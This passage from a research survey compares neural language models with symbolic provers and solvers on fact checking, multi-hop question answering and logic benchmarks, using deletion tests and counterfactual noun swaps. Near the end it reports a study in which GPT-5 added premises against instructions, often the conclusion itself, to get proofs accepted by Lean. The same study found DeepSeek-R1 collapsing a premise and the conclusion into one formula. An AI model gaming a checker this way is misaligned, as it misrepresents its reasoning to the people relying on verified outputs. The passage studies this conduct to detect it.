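Fact checking provides a more direct comparison between explicit proofs and neural classifiers on ordinary text. *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) describes a system that decides whether Wikipedia sentences support a claim, refute it or leave it undecided. A neural network divides the claim into phrases, pairs each with a phrase from the evidence and labels how they relate. If the claim calls a book a "short story" and the evidence calls it a "novel", the label is "alternation", meaning that the two descriptions cannot both be true. A fixed procedure then determines the verdict from the sequence of labels alone.

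Krishna and colleagues compared ProoFVer with two neural classifiers, KGAT and CorefBERT. The systems trained on FEVER, a large collection of claims, some of which give away their verdicts through their wording alone. Symmetric FEVER is a smaller collection of counterfactual examples designed to expose models that rely on such wording. Krishna and colleagues compared the systems before and after further training on 708 of these examples.

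| Accuracy (%) | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | FEVER, after further training | Symmetric FEVER, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 89.07 | 81.70 | 86.41 | 85.88 |
| CorefBERT | 88.26 | 68.49 | 78.79 | 85.45 |
| KGAT | 86.02 | 65.73 | 76.67 | 84.94 |

ProoFVer and CorefBERT were almost equally accurate on FEVER, but ProoFVer's accuracy fell 7.4 points on Symmetric FEVER, while CorefBERT's fell 19.8. This is one of the better results for explicit reasoning on real text. Further training almost closed the gap, but it lowered both classifiers' accuracy on FEVER by more than nine points.

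However, this correlation is between a claim's wording and its verdict, and doesn't involve the evidence. Relying on it is more like guessing WikiHop answers without the documents than like word matching.

Another of Krishna and colleagues' measures tests the 2019 conjecture more directly. They counted how often extra retrieved sentences, which tend to resemble the claim, changed a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". This happened for 6.2% of claims with ProoFVer, 10.3% with CorefBERT and 12.4% with KGAT. ProoFVer was also accurate, so its lower rate did not come from giving every claim the same verdict.

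The difference may not be due to the proofs. ProoFVer builds on BART and the two classifiers on versions of RoBERTa, a different language model. ProoFVer also trained on proofs that Krishna and colleagues generated using a dictionary database, Wikidata and records of how annotators had altered each claim. With neither those records nor a classifier's predictions in their place, its accuracy on FEVER's development claims fell to 58.3%. A fair test would give a neural classifier the same information.

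ProoFVer could also take a concept shortcut. Because the network chooses the labels, it could in principle predict the verdict first and then pick labels that produce it. On 300 claims, the evidence words in ProoFVer's proofs closely matched human choices (F1 93.3), which makes this less likely as a general explanation. But one printed proof has the same labels whether or not the claim contains the word "mistakenly". ProoFVer accepted the claim that a song "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh because the evidence names him as its producer.

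### Answering without connecting the facts

Deleting evidence can reveal whether a model relies on only part of it, without anyone having to guess which shortcut the model uses. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of this test in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* They trained separate models on HotpotQA with either both supporting passages or only the one containing the answer. Having both passages, in the right order, raised the F1 score of BERT, a neural language model, only from 77.86 to 79.15. Adding a component that compares the passages raised it to 80.77, so the other passage contained useful information that BERT had mostly failed to use.

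*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a measure of disconnected reasoning, in which a model reaches an answer without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another. Its example question is which country became independent when the Cold War began. One document says the Cold War began in 1947, and another says India became independent in 1947. A model can answer "India" without using the date if no other document mentions a country's independence.

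For a question with two supporting facts, the test has three steps:

1. Remove one fact and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that fact, remove the other one and do the same.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers.

If that answer is right, the model did not need to see the facts together. Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the model's scores on the original question and on this test, and attribute it to disconnected reasoning. When there are more than two facts, they try every way of dividing them into two groups and keep the highest score.

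XLNet, a neural language model from 2019, had an F1 score of 71.9 on HotpotQA, and disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points of it. A much simpler neural model had about as many points that disconnected reasoning could not account for, so most of XLNet's improvement over it did not require combining facts. To check their test, Trivedi and colleagues ran it on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. As expected, this version scored nearly the same on the test as on the original questions.

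They also made the questions harder to answer by disconnected reasoning. They added versions of each question with a fact missing, which a model had to recognise as unanswerable, and gave credit only if it judged every version correctly. An XLNet trained specifically to use disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 on the original answers but 40.7 under this rule. When the model also had to identify the supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning could still earn 36 points under the rule, compared with 47 with Jiang and Bansal's fake documents and 33 with both.

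Disconnected reasoning includes word matching and guessing by answer type, as in the India example. It can also include recalling facts from memory. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalises a model that has memorised the missing fact and connects it correctly to the rest. This became a much larger problem as language models memorised more facts.

### Removing one piece of evidence at a time

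In their deletion test, Tao and colleagues removed one required piece of evidence at a time from questions that 2026 models had answered correctly. They summarise the results as the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR):

BNR = (1/|C|) Σ (1/kᵢ) Σ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

Here C is the set of questions the model answered correctly at first, and kᵢ is the number of pieces of evidence that question i requires. The outer sum runs over the questions in C, and the inner sum runs over the pieces each question requires. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without piece h, and 0 otherwise. If the model needed only one of a question's three pieces, that question contributes 1/3. A BNR of 100% means that every removal made the model fail.

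Models could also fail because cutting text disrupts the passage. Tao and colleagues therefore ran a matched deletion control, removing a similar amount of background text and leaving the evidence alone. The table shows averages over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The last two collections contain false chains of facts, which their makers added to mislead models.

| Collection | BNR (%) | Accuracy with full text (%) | Change, evidence removed (points) | Change, background removed (points) |
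|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | −22.0 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | −11.5 | +0.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | −14.1 | +0.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | −27.5 | −3.9 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | −43.0 | −1.4 |

Removing background text barely changed the models' performance on the three standard collections, so the losses in the "evidence removed" column come from the missing evidence. But the models usually did not need any particular piece of evidence.

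MuSiQue's low BNR is notable because MuSiQue had filtered out questions with obvious shortcuts. It hid the linking entity in each final sub-question and discarded the sub-question if a neural model could still answer it too well. Only 26.5% survived. This filter removes final steps that are easy without the linking entity, but it doesn't detect when a model already knows what the entity is.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with their REALHOP method. They replaced the entities with invented ones, so that a model could not answer from memory, and split some facts into two sentences that a model must combine. They also added complete, competing chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, on display at the Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, on display at the West Museum. Because the text mentions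 two museums, a model asked about the son's manuscript can't answer by naming the only museum it finds.

Average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. With the full text, the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. They kept about 6% of their initially correct answers when a piece of evidence was removed, compared with 90% to 93% after the control deletion. Human reviewers judged 98 of 100 sampled questions sound.

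### Memory or a query-text correlation?

A model can also answer correctly after a deletion because it remembers the answer or finds a second route through the text, so a low BNR alone is not evidence of a query-text correlation. Suppose a model answered MuSiQue questions by always finding the final passage through word matching and ignoring the rest. It would fail when that passage was missing and succeed after every other deletion. Its BNR would be 1/2 on questions with two steps, 1/3 with three and 1/4 with four. The 790 questions include 430 with two steps, 244 with three and 116 with four, so its average BNR would be about 41%.

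The actual figure, 27.4%, is lower, so word matching alone cannot explain it. If the questions answered correctly had the same mix of lengths, the models must have kept at least a third of their correct answers without the passage that contained the answer. They must have memorized those answers, guessed them or found them elsewhere in the text.

Tao and colleagues' test of REALHOP's components also points to memory. They measured BNR on 73 questions while adding the changes in stages:

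| Version of the questions | Accuracy (%) | BNR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented entities and rewritten evidence | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with all competing paths | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Replacing the entities and rewriting the evidence accounted for about half of the total rise in BNR. Invented names should mostly prevent recall, so much of the original robustness to deletion probably came from memory. The estimate is rough because the rewriting also split some facts into parts.

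The competing paths accounted for the other half. Before Tao and colleagues added them, the models could often answer without one of the facts even though they could not have remembered it. Word matching could explain this, and so could answer type, as when only one museum appears in the text. The models could also have been making a sensible guess, since the prompt for the MuSiQue questions asked only for an answer and did not offer the option of saying that the passages were insufficient. A model that reasons properly from complete evidence could still name the only museum left when a fact is missing. BNR measures what a model can do without the evidence, and this does not always show how the model answers when it has the evidence.

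Accuracy with the full text is more informative on this point, because competing paths work much like Jiang and Bansal's fake documents. On the 73 questions, competing paths lowered the average accuracy of the three 2026 models from 93.0% to 82.8%. The accuracy of six earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell from 58.8% to 19.5%. Newer neural models are therefore much harder to mislead in this way, even though they use no symbolic prover. On the full set of rebuilt questions, however, the three models still gave the answer at the end of a competing path 11% to 20% of the time, and these answers made up about two thirds of their errors.

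Some models do well even when the pieces of evidence are far apart. Tao and colleagues also built 216 questions over documents of up to about 575,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% of them correctly, and the lowest-scoring of the 16 models tested answered 26.1%.

A model's written reasoning does not show which explanation is right. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) annotated 1,080 responses from six language models. On MuSiQue, the larger models often answered correctly, but only 45% to 65% of their reasoning followed the required steps exactly. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap between answer accuracy and exact reasoning. The most common fault was consulting extra documents, which is inefficient but not a sign of a shortcut. The written steps also may not match how the model reached its answer.

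Researchers could separate memory from query-text correlations by asking each question in three ways: with no documents, with one fact missing, and with that fact still missing but the question's distinctive words moved to an unrelated passage. A right answer with no documents would point to memory or a lucky guess. If the model answered correctly with the fact missing but changed its answer when the words moved, a query-text correlation would be the likelier explanation. Reporting BNR separately for each step would also help, since word matching can't find an answer that is no longer in the text.

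### What BNR would show about a prover

Tao and colleagues measured only language models, and no one appears to have published a BNR for a symbolic prover. If a prover uses exact matching and every proof needs the deleted fact, it cannot answer without that fact, so its BNR would almost certainly be 100% unless the documents contain another route to the answer. A high score would confirm that the prover cannot answer from memory, but not that it had extracted the right facts.

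In NLProlog, weak unification can replace missing evidence. In the paper's proof about the concert hall, NLProlog treated the hall as Saint Petersburg and then used a sentence about the city. Deleting the sentence that places the hall in Saint Petersburg would leave that proof intact, and NLProlog would still answer "Russia". A test that deletes this sentence would penalize NLProlog just as it would penalize a language model that remembered where the hall was.

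Researchers could run this test on 2WikiMultiHopQA by removing the listed supporting facts one at a time and evaluating NLProlog, NLProlog without its rules, and a neural model that reads the same extracted triples. They would have to keep competing sentences, such as the one about the orchestra from Finland. Otherwise a prover could get the right answer without the missing fact because no other candidate had a proof.

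## Language models that pass the inference to a logic solver

NLProlog scores how well a sentence matches a relation while it is building a proof. In LINC and Logic-LM, two systems from 2023, a language model settles these matches beforehand by translating the whole problem into formal logic. A solver that requires exact matches then works out the answer. The solver doesn't receive the original sentences, so their wording and plausibility can affect the translation but not the solver's inference.

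### From sentences to a verdict

These systems usually face a list of premises and a conclusion, and must answer True, False or Uncertain. The example below is adapted from a prompt that Bansal and colleagues gave their models:

```
All paper is woodware.
    all x. (Paper(x) -> Woodware(x))
All woodware is dispensable.
    all x. (Woodware(x) -> Dispensable(x))
All dispensable things are environment-friendly.
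    all x. (Dispensable(x) -> EnvironmentFriendly(x))
A worksheet is paper or environment-friendly.
    Paper(worksheet) | EnvironmentFriendly(worksheet)

Conclusion: A worksheet is not dispensable.
    -Dispensable(worksheet)
```

The solver can prove that the worksheet is environment-friendly, since paper is too. It can't prove or disprove that the worksheet is dispensable, so it correctly answers Uncertain.

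Suppose the language model reverses the third rule and writes that all environment-friendly things are dispensable. The worksheet is then dispensable whether or not it is paper, and the solver answers False. Every step of this proof is valid, but one premise isn't in the text. Other translation errors can prevent the solver from finding a proof. For example, if the model writes `Dispensable` in one formula and `DispensableThing` in another, the solver treats them as unrelated.

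The two original systems handle failed translations differently. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu et al., 2023) asks the language model for ten translations, runs each through the solver Prover9, and takes the most common answer among those that run. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak et al., 2023) returns the solver's error message to the language model and asks it to correct the formulas. If no translation runs, a system can guess, count the question as wrong, or let the language model answer directly. The last option may raise accuracy, but it also brings back whatever correlations the language model relies on.

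In early results, the benefit of using a solver depended heavily on the kind of text. Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without LINC, a method that passes the inference to a logic solver. They used FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts in fairly natural English, and ProofWriter, whose sentences are generated by a program. On ProofWriter, LINC scored 98.3%, 26 points more than GPT-4 reasoning step by step in words. On FOLIO, LINC scored 72.5% and GPT-4 reasoning in words scored 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

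The two methods also made different mistakes on FOLIO. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4 alone. But it solved only 60% of the problems whose correct answer was True or False, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Translating text into logic tends to lose information. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. The language model's translation left out that Harry is a person, so the solver could not conclude that he gained knowledge.

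### Swapping the nouns

Bansal and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of sensitivity in such systems. They use 81 FOLIO problems and a counterfactual version of each, in which Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the main nouns by hand with implausible ones.

Bansal and colleagues tested five language models in four ways. The model answered directly, reasoned in words, wrote logical formulas and then chose the answer itself, or translated the problem for the logic solver Prover9, as in LINC. Each method used eight worked examples and a vote over ten attempts. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap, with changes calculated from the published accuracies.

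| Model | Direct answer (%) | Formulas, no solver (%) | Reasoning in words (%) | LINC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.2 → 44.4 (−40.7) | 87.7 → 65.4 (−22.2) | 87.7 → 61.7 (−25.9) | 60.5 → 56.8 (−3.7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 → 65.4 (−18.5) | 86.4 → 76.5 (−9.9) | 87.7 → 86.4 (−1.2) | 66.7 → 66.7 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 → 48.1 (−38.3) | 87.7 → 72.8 (−14.8) | 92.6 → 72.8 (−19.8) | 60.5 → 55.6 (−4.9) |
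| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 → 72.8 (−17.3) | 87.7 → 75.3 (−12.3) | 92.6 → 90.1 (−2.5) | 69.1 → 66.7 (−2.5) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6 → 81.5 (−11.1) | 91.4 → 86.4 (−4.9) | 88.9 → 90.1 (+1.2) | 70.4 → 74.1 (+3.7) |

LINC's score never fell by more than five points, and none of its changes was statistically significant. Scores for direct answers fell significantly with all five models. Scores for reasoning in words fell significantly with Mistral and Llama, but with the other three models they were about as stable as LINC's.

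With every model, it was also 5 to 23 points more accurate than LINC on the counterfactual problems, so working without the solver would have been better even if all the statements had been implausible.

The second column is the fairest test of the solver because the model writes formulas in both methods, and the main difference is what produces the answer. Accuracy fell by 12.8 points on average without the solver, compared with 1.5 points for LINC, so writing formulas was not enough to make the models stable. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model that chooses the answer itself still has access to the original sentences.

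Bansal and colleagues tried to make LINC more accurate by having the model explain each premise before translating it. On the full FOLIO validation set of 204 problems, this raised average accuracy across the five models from 59.0% to 64.6%, compared with 70.1% for reasoning in words. The version with explanations was about as stable as LINC on the swapped problems, so improving the translation need not reduce robustness.

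### Did LINC have less far to fall?

LINC started 19 to 32 points below reasoning in words, so its small drop may partly reflect its low starting accuracy. Counting only accuracy above 33%, the score expected from guessing among three answers, adjusts for this. Mistral lost 48% of its advantage over guessing when it reasoned in words and 14% with LINC. Llama lost 33% in words and 18% with LINC. The adjustment narrows the gap between the two methods, especially for Llama, but LINC still loses less.

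This adjustment does not account for correct answers that result from faulty translations. LINC answers Uncertain whenever a translation loses a necessary link, and that is the right answer for about a third of FOLIO problems. When LINC is right for this reason, it will usually still be right after the nouns change. If every translation lost a link, LINC would always answer Uncertain, score about 34% on both versions and appear fully robust to the change.

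In Bansal and colleagues' breakdown for Qwen2.5 7B, LINC gave nearly the same mix of answers before and after the swap, while about 20% of the problems moved from True to False when the model answered directly. LINC's answers were stable, but the breakdown doesn't show how much of that stability comes from sound proofs. A better count would include only problems whose answer is True or False and which both methods solved in their original form.

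The set is also small, with 81 problems. LINC's largest drop, 4.9 points, is four problems, and a test this small could easily miss a real drop of that size. Mistral's drop of 21 problems when reasoning in words is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Irrelevant sentences and negated premises

Adding irrelevant text produced the opposite result. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested seven language models on LogicBench, a set of 520 yes-or-no logic questions. They put unrelated sentences before the premises: facts from Wikipedia, statements from other logic problems such as "All dresses are clothes", or tautologies such as "True is not false". Separately, they negated one premise so that it contradicted common knowledge, such as "all men are immortal", and reversed the right answer.

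| GPT-4o-mini | Original (%) | Wikipedia facts (%) | Logical statements (%) | Tautologies (%) | Negated premise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 80 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 68 |
| Translation and solver | 84 | 82 | 73 | 79 | 64 |

Averaged over the seven models, adding irrelevant sentences barely changed the accuracy of reasoning in words but lowered that of the solver pipeline by 4 to 11 points. Irrelevant premises do not change a solver's answer, but the language model has to recognise them as irrelevant or translate them correctly. Often it translated them into formulas that the solver could not parse. The problem was worst for sentences that looked like logical statements. With irrelevant sentences added, the three weakest models produced usable formulas for at most 37% of the questions, and for as few as 4%.

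The fallback made these drops larger. When a translation failed, Hoppe and colleagues guessed at random, which is right half the time. If a pipeline is 90% accurate whenever its formulas run, it scores 84% when 85% of them run but only 74% when 60% run, even though the solver and the successful translations are no worse. When Hoppe and colleagues counted only questions whose formulas ran, the pipeline beat reasoning in words for most kinds of noise. Those questions may have been easier, but the result suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from syntax errors and guessing.

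Asking the language model to correct its formulas using error messages reduced syntax errors but did not consistently improve accuracy, so many corrected formulas must still have meant the wrong thing. In a preliminary test, Bansal and colleagues similarly found that more formulas ran after correction but accuracy fell.

Negated premises lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points on average for every method. Syntax errors did not increase, so Hoppe and colleagues conclude that the pipeline's translations were wrong in meaning. The language model may have written what it learned about men in training instead of the premise, or mishandled the extra "not". Part of the drop could also come from a different mix of answers, since about 65% of the original questions have a negative answer, while the 160 questions in the negated set are split evenly between the two answers.

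### Believable conclusions that don't follow

SemEval-2026 Task 11, a public competition, tested whether systems can separate an argument's validity from its believability. The arguments are syllogisms, with two premises and a conclusion. One example has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises: not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, and therefore every canine is a mammal.

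The competition measured bias by a "content effect". Writing A for accuracy, V and I for valid and invalid arguments, and B and U for believable and unbelievable ones, it is

CE = ¼ ( |A_VB − A_VU| + |A_IB − A_IU| + |A_VB − A_IB| + |A_VU − A_IU| ).

The first two terms measure sensitivity to believability, and the last two measure a tendency to call arguments valid or invalid regardless of content. A system can therefore have a large measured content effect even if content doesn't influence its answers.

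Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, made a well-matched comparison with Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model. On 500 syllogisms, they let it judge the arguments directly, translate them for Prover9, or translate them and then judge the formulas itself. They also derived the content effect to expect from chance alone. For a system with the same accuracy a in each of four groups of N arguments, it is about

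200 √[ a(1 − a) / (πN) ].

The last column applies this formula with 125 arguments per group.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Content effect | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, then Prover9 | 95.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Translation, then the model's own verdict | 79.2 | 20.2 | 4.1 |
| Direct verdict from the text | 84.2 | 14.7 | 3.7 |

Here the solver made the system more accurate and less sensitive to spurious correlations. The first two methods use the same formulas, so the difference between them comes from the inference. The formulas keep English words as names, and those words could still affect the model's inference but not Prover9's.

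The trade-off that Bansal and colleagues found therefore depends on how hard the translation is and is not inherent in using a solver. Syllogisms are easier to translate because they are short and follow a few fixed patterns. Notation still mattered, though, and syntax errors can be mistaken for bias. When Kartáč and colleagues had the model write directly in Prover9's syntax instead of the more familiar LaTeX, 18% of the formulas contained syntax errors, accuracy fell to 86.0%, and the content effect rose to 12.2.

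In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), five combinations of language models and prompts voted on each of 960 syllogisms, and the solver Z3 decided only when the vote was three to two. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%, and the content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85. Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute the improvement to the solver correcting content-biased errors, but their accuracies for the four groups suggest a different explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those accuracies.

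| Method | Valid, believable (%) | Valid, unbelievable (%) | Invalid, believable (%) | Invalid, unbelievable (%) | Mean gap by believability | Mean gap by validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote alone | 95.9 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Vote, with Z3 on close calls | 95.6 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Z3 alone | 50.5 | 53.9 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 2.1 | 45.4 |

The gap between believable and unbelievable arguments was tiny without the solver, and adding the solver did not shrink it. Z3 instead corrected a tendency to accept invalid arguments. On its own, Z3 rejected nearly half of the valid ones, because a mistranslated premise usually breaks a valid proof and rarely creates one by accident.

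Z3 overruled the majority 30 times and was correct in 19 of those cases. All 11 wrong decisions rejected valid arguments, and Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute them to translation errors. For example, one premise was that there are no humans that are not made of glass. The language model dropped one of the negatives and wrote that no humans are made of glass. Eight of the 11 arguments were unbelievable, so content may have influenced the translation, but there are too few cases to tell.

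Other entries show that a system can do well on this task without a general solver, or without any symbolic step. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) reduced each syllogism to its form and looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, and got a perfect score on the English task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on syllogisms whose nouns they had replaced with abstract placeholders. Without a solver, it reached 96.3% accuracy and a content effect of 2.15. Kartáč and colleagues' system had 95.3% accuracy and a content effect of 3.21 on the official test. On a test of 191 arguments, a system with 95% accuracy would have a content effect of about 3.5 by chance, so differences this small mean little. By their analysis, only four submissions had a content effect clearly above chance.

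Ordinary step-by-step prompting is less reliable than such training. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reason step by step but still justify the verdict that fits their world knowledge.

### Stronger models and unfaithful proofs

The models in Bansal and colleagues' study are small, and newer reasoning models score higher on FOLIO. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 203 FOLIO problems. The models scored 85% and 87% on outputs accepted by Lean, a program that checks proofs, compared with 77% for the best result in the 2025 study. Each model wrote both the formulas and the proof. Lean checked the proof but didn't search for one, so the models did the reasoning themselves, though they could revise it after an error message.

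No one appears to have published results for a late-2026 model on the noun-swapped problems, with or without a solver. The nearest evidence is that GPT-5 scored perfectly on logic puzzles with random strings in place of words. This suggests that the strongest models may have little sensitivity to spurious correlations left for a solver to remove.

A solver can still help with long searches. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) found that a solver helped only on problems that leave little unstated but have many possible combinations to try, such as puzzles that require repeated backtracking. On short deductions, GPT-4o did better without a solver. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains a language model to call a solver several times while it works on a problem, and reports large gains on logic tasks, including kinds the model had not trained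 on. *SAT-RL* aims to handle harder problems, which is a different benefit from resisting spurious correlations.

Kim and colleagues also looked for proofs that Lean accepts but whose premises misstate the text. When one model wrote both the formulas and the proof in a single pass, they found little sign that it was misstating premises to get a proof. But GPT-5 added premises of its own, against instructions, in 107 of 909 runs where they fixed the formulas before asking for a proof. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. They could detect these additions by comparing the two stages.

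DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to detect because they occurred in the original translation. In one problem, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that the country that wins the most medals in a host city has won the most at the Games held there. DeepSeek-R1 left out this rule and translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula. This made the proof trivial, and the answer, True, was correct. As with a concept shortcut, checking the answer and the validity of the proof would not reveal the mistake.

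### World knowledge and shared words

Noun swaps, negated premises and unbelievable conclusions all test reliance on world knowledge, whereas the 2019 conjecture was about query-text correlations. In a solver pipeline, such a correlation can affect the translation when the language model decides which phrases get the same symbol. In the Olympic example, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same formula to a premise and a conclusion that share their first eight words but end differently. Its written reasoning noted the ambiguity, so it may have merged them for convenience rather than because of the shared words. If the last Olympics had been held elsewhere, the same translation would have produced a valid proof of a false conclusion.

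Kartáč and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant premises tests the conjecture more directly than the other experiments do. They added three to five premises to each syllogism, taken from other syllogisms that shared nouns with it. The solver pipeline's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.2%, while the same model judging the text directly fell only from 84.2% to 83.4%. The pipeline remained more accurate but was more sensitive to the added premises. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct, since an added premise could make an invalid conclusion follow, and the solver would then be marked wrong for accepting it. The drop did not recur on the official test, where the pipeline scored 97.4% with irrelevant premises and 95.3% without them, but there is no matching result for the model alone.

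The solver was much better than the language model at identifying which premises were necessary. It removed each premise's formula in turn and checked whether the proof still held. Its F1 score was 87.8, compared with 72.7 for the language model working from the same formulas and 64.1 for the language model working from the text.
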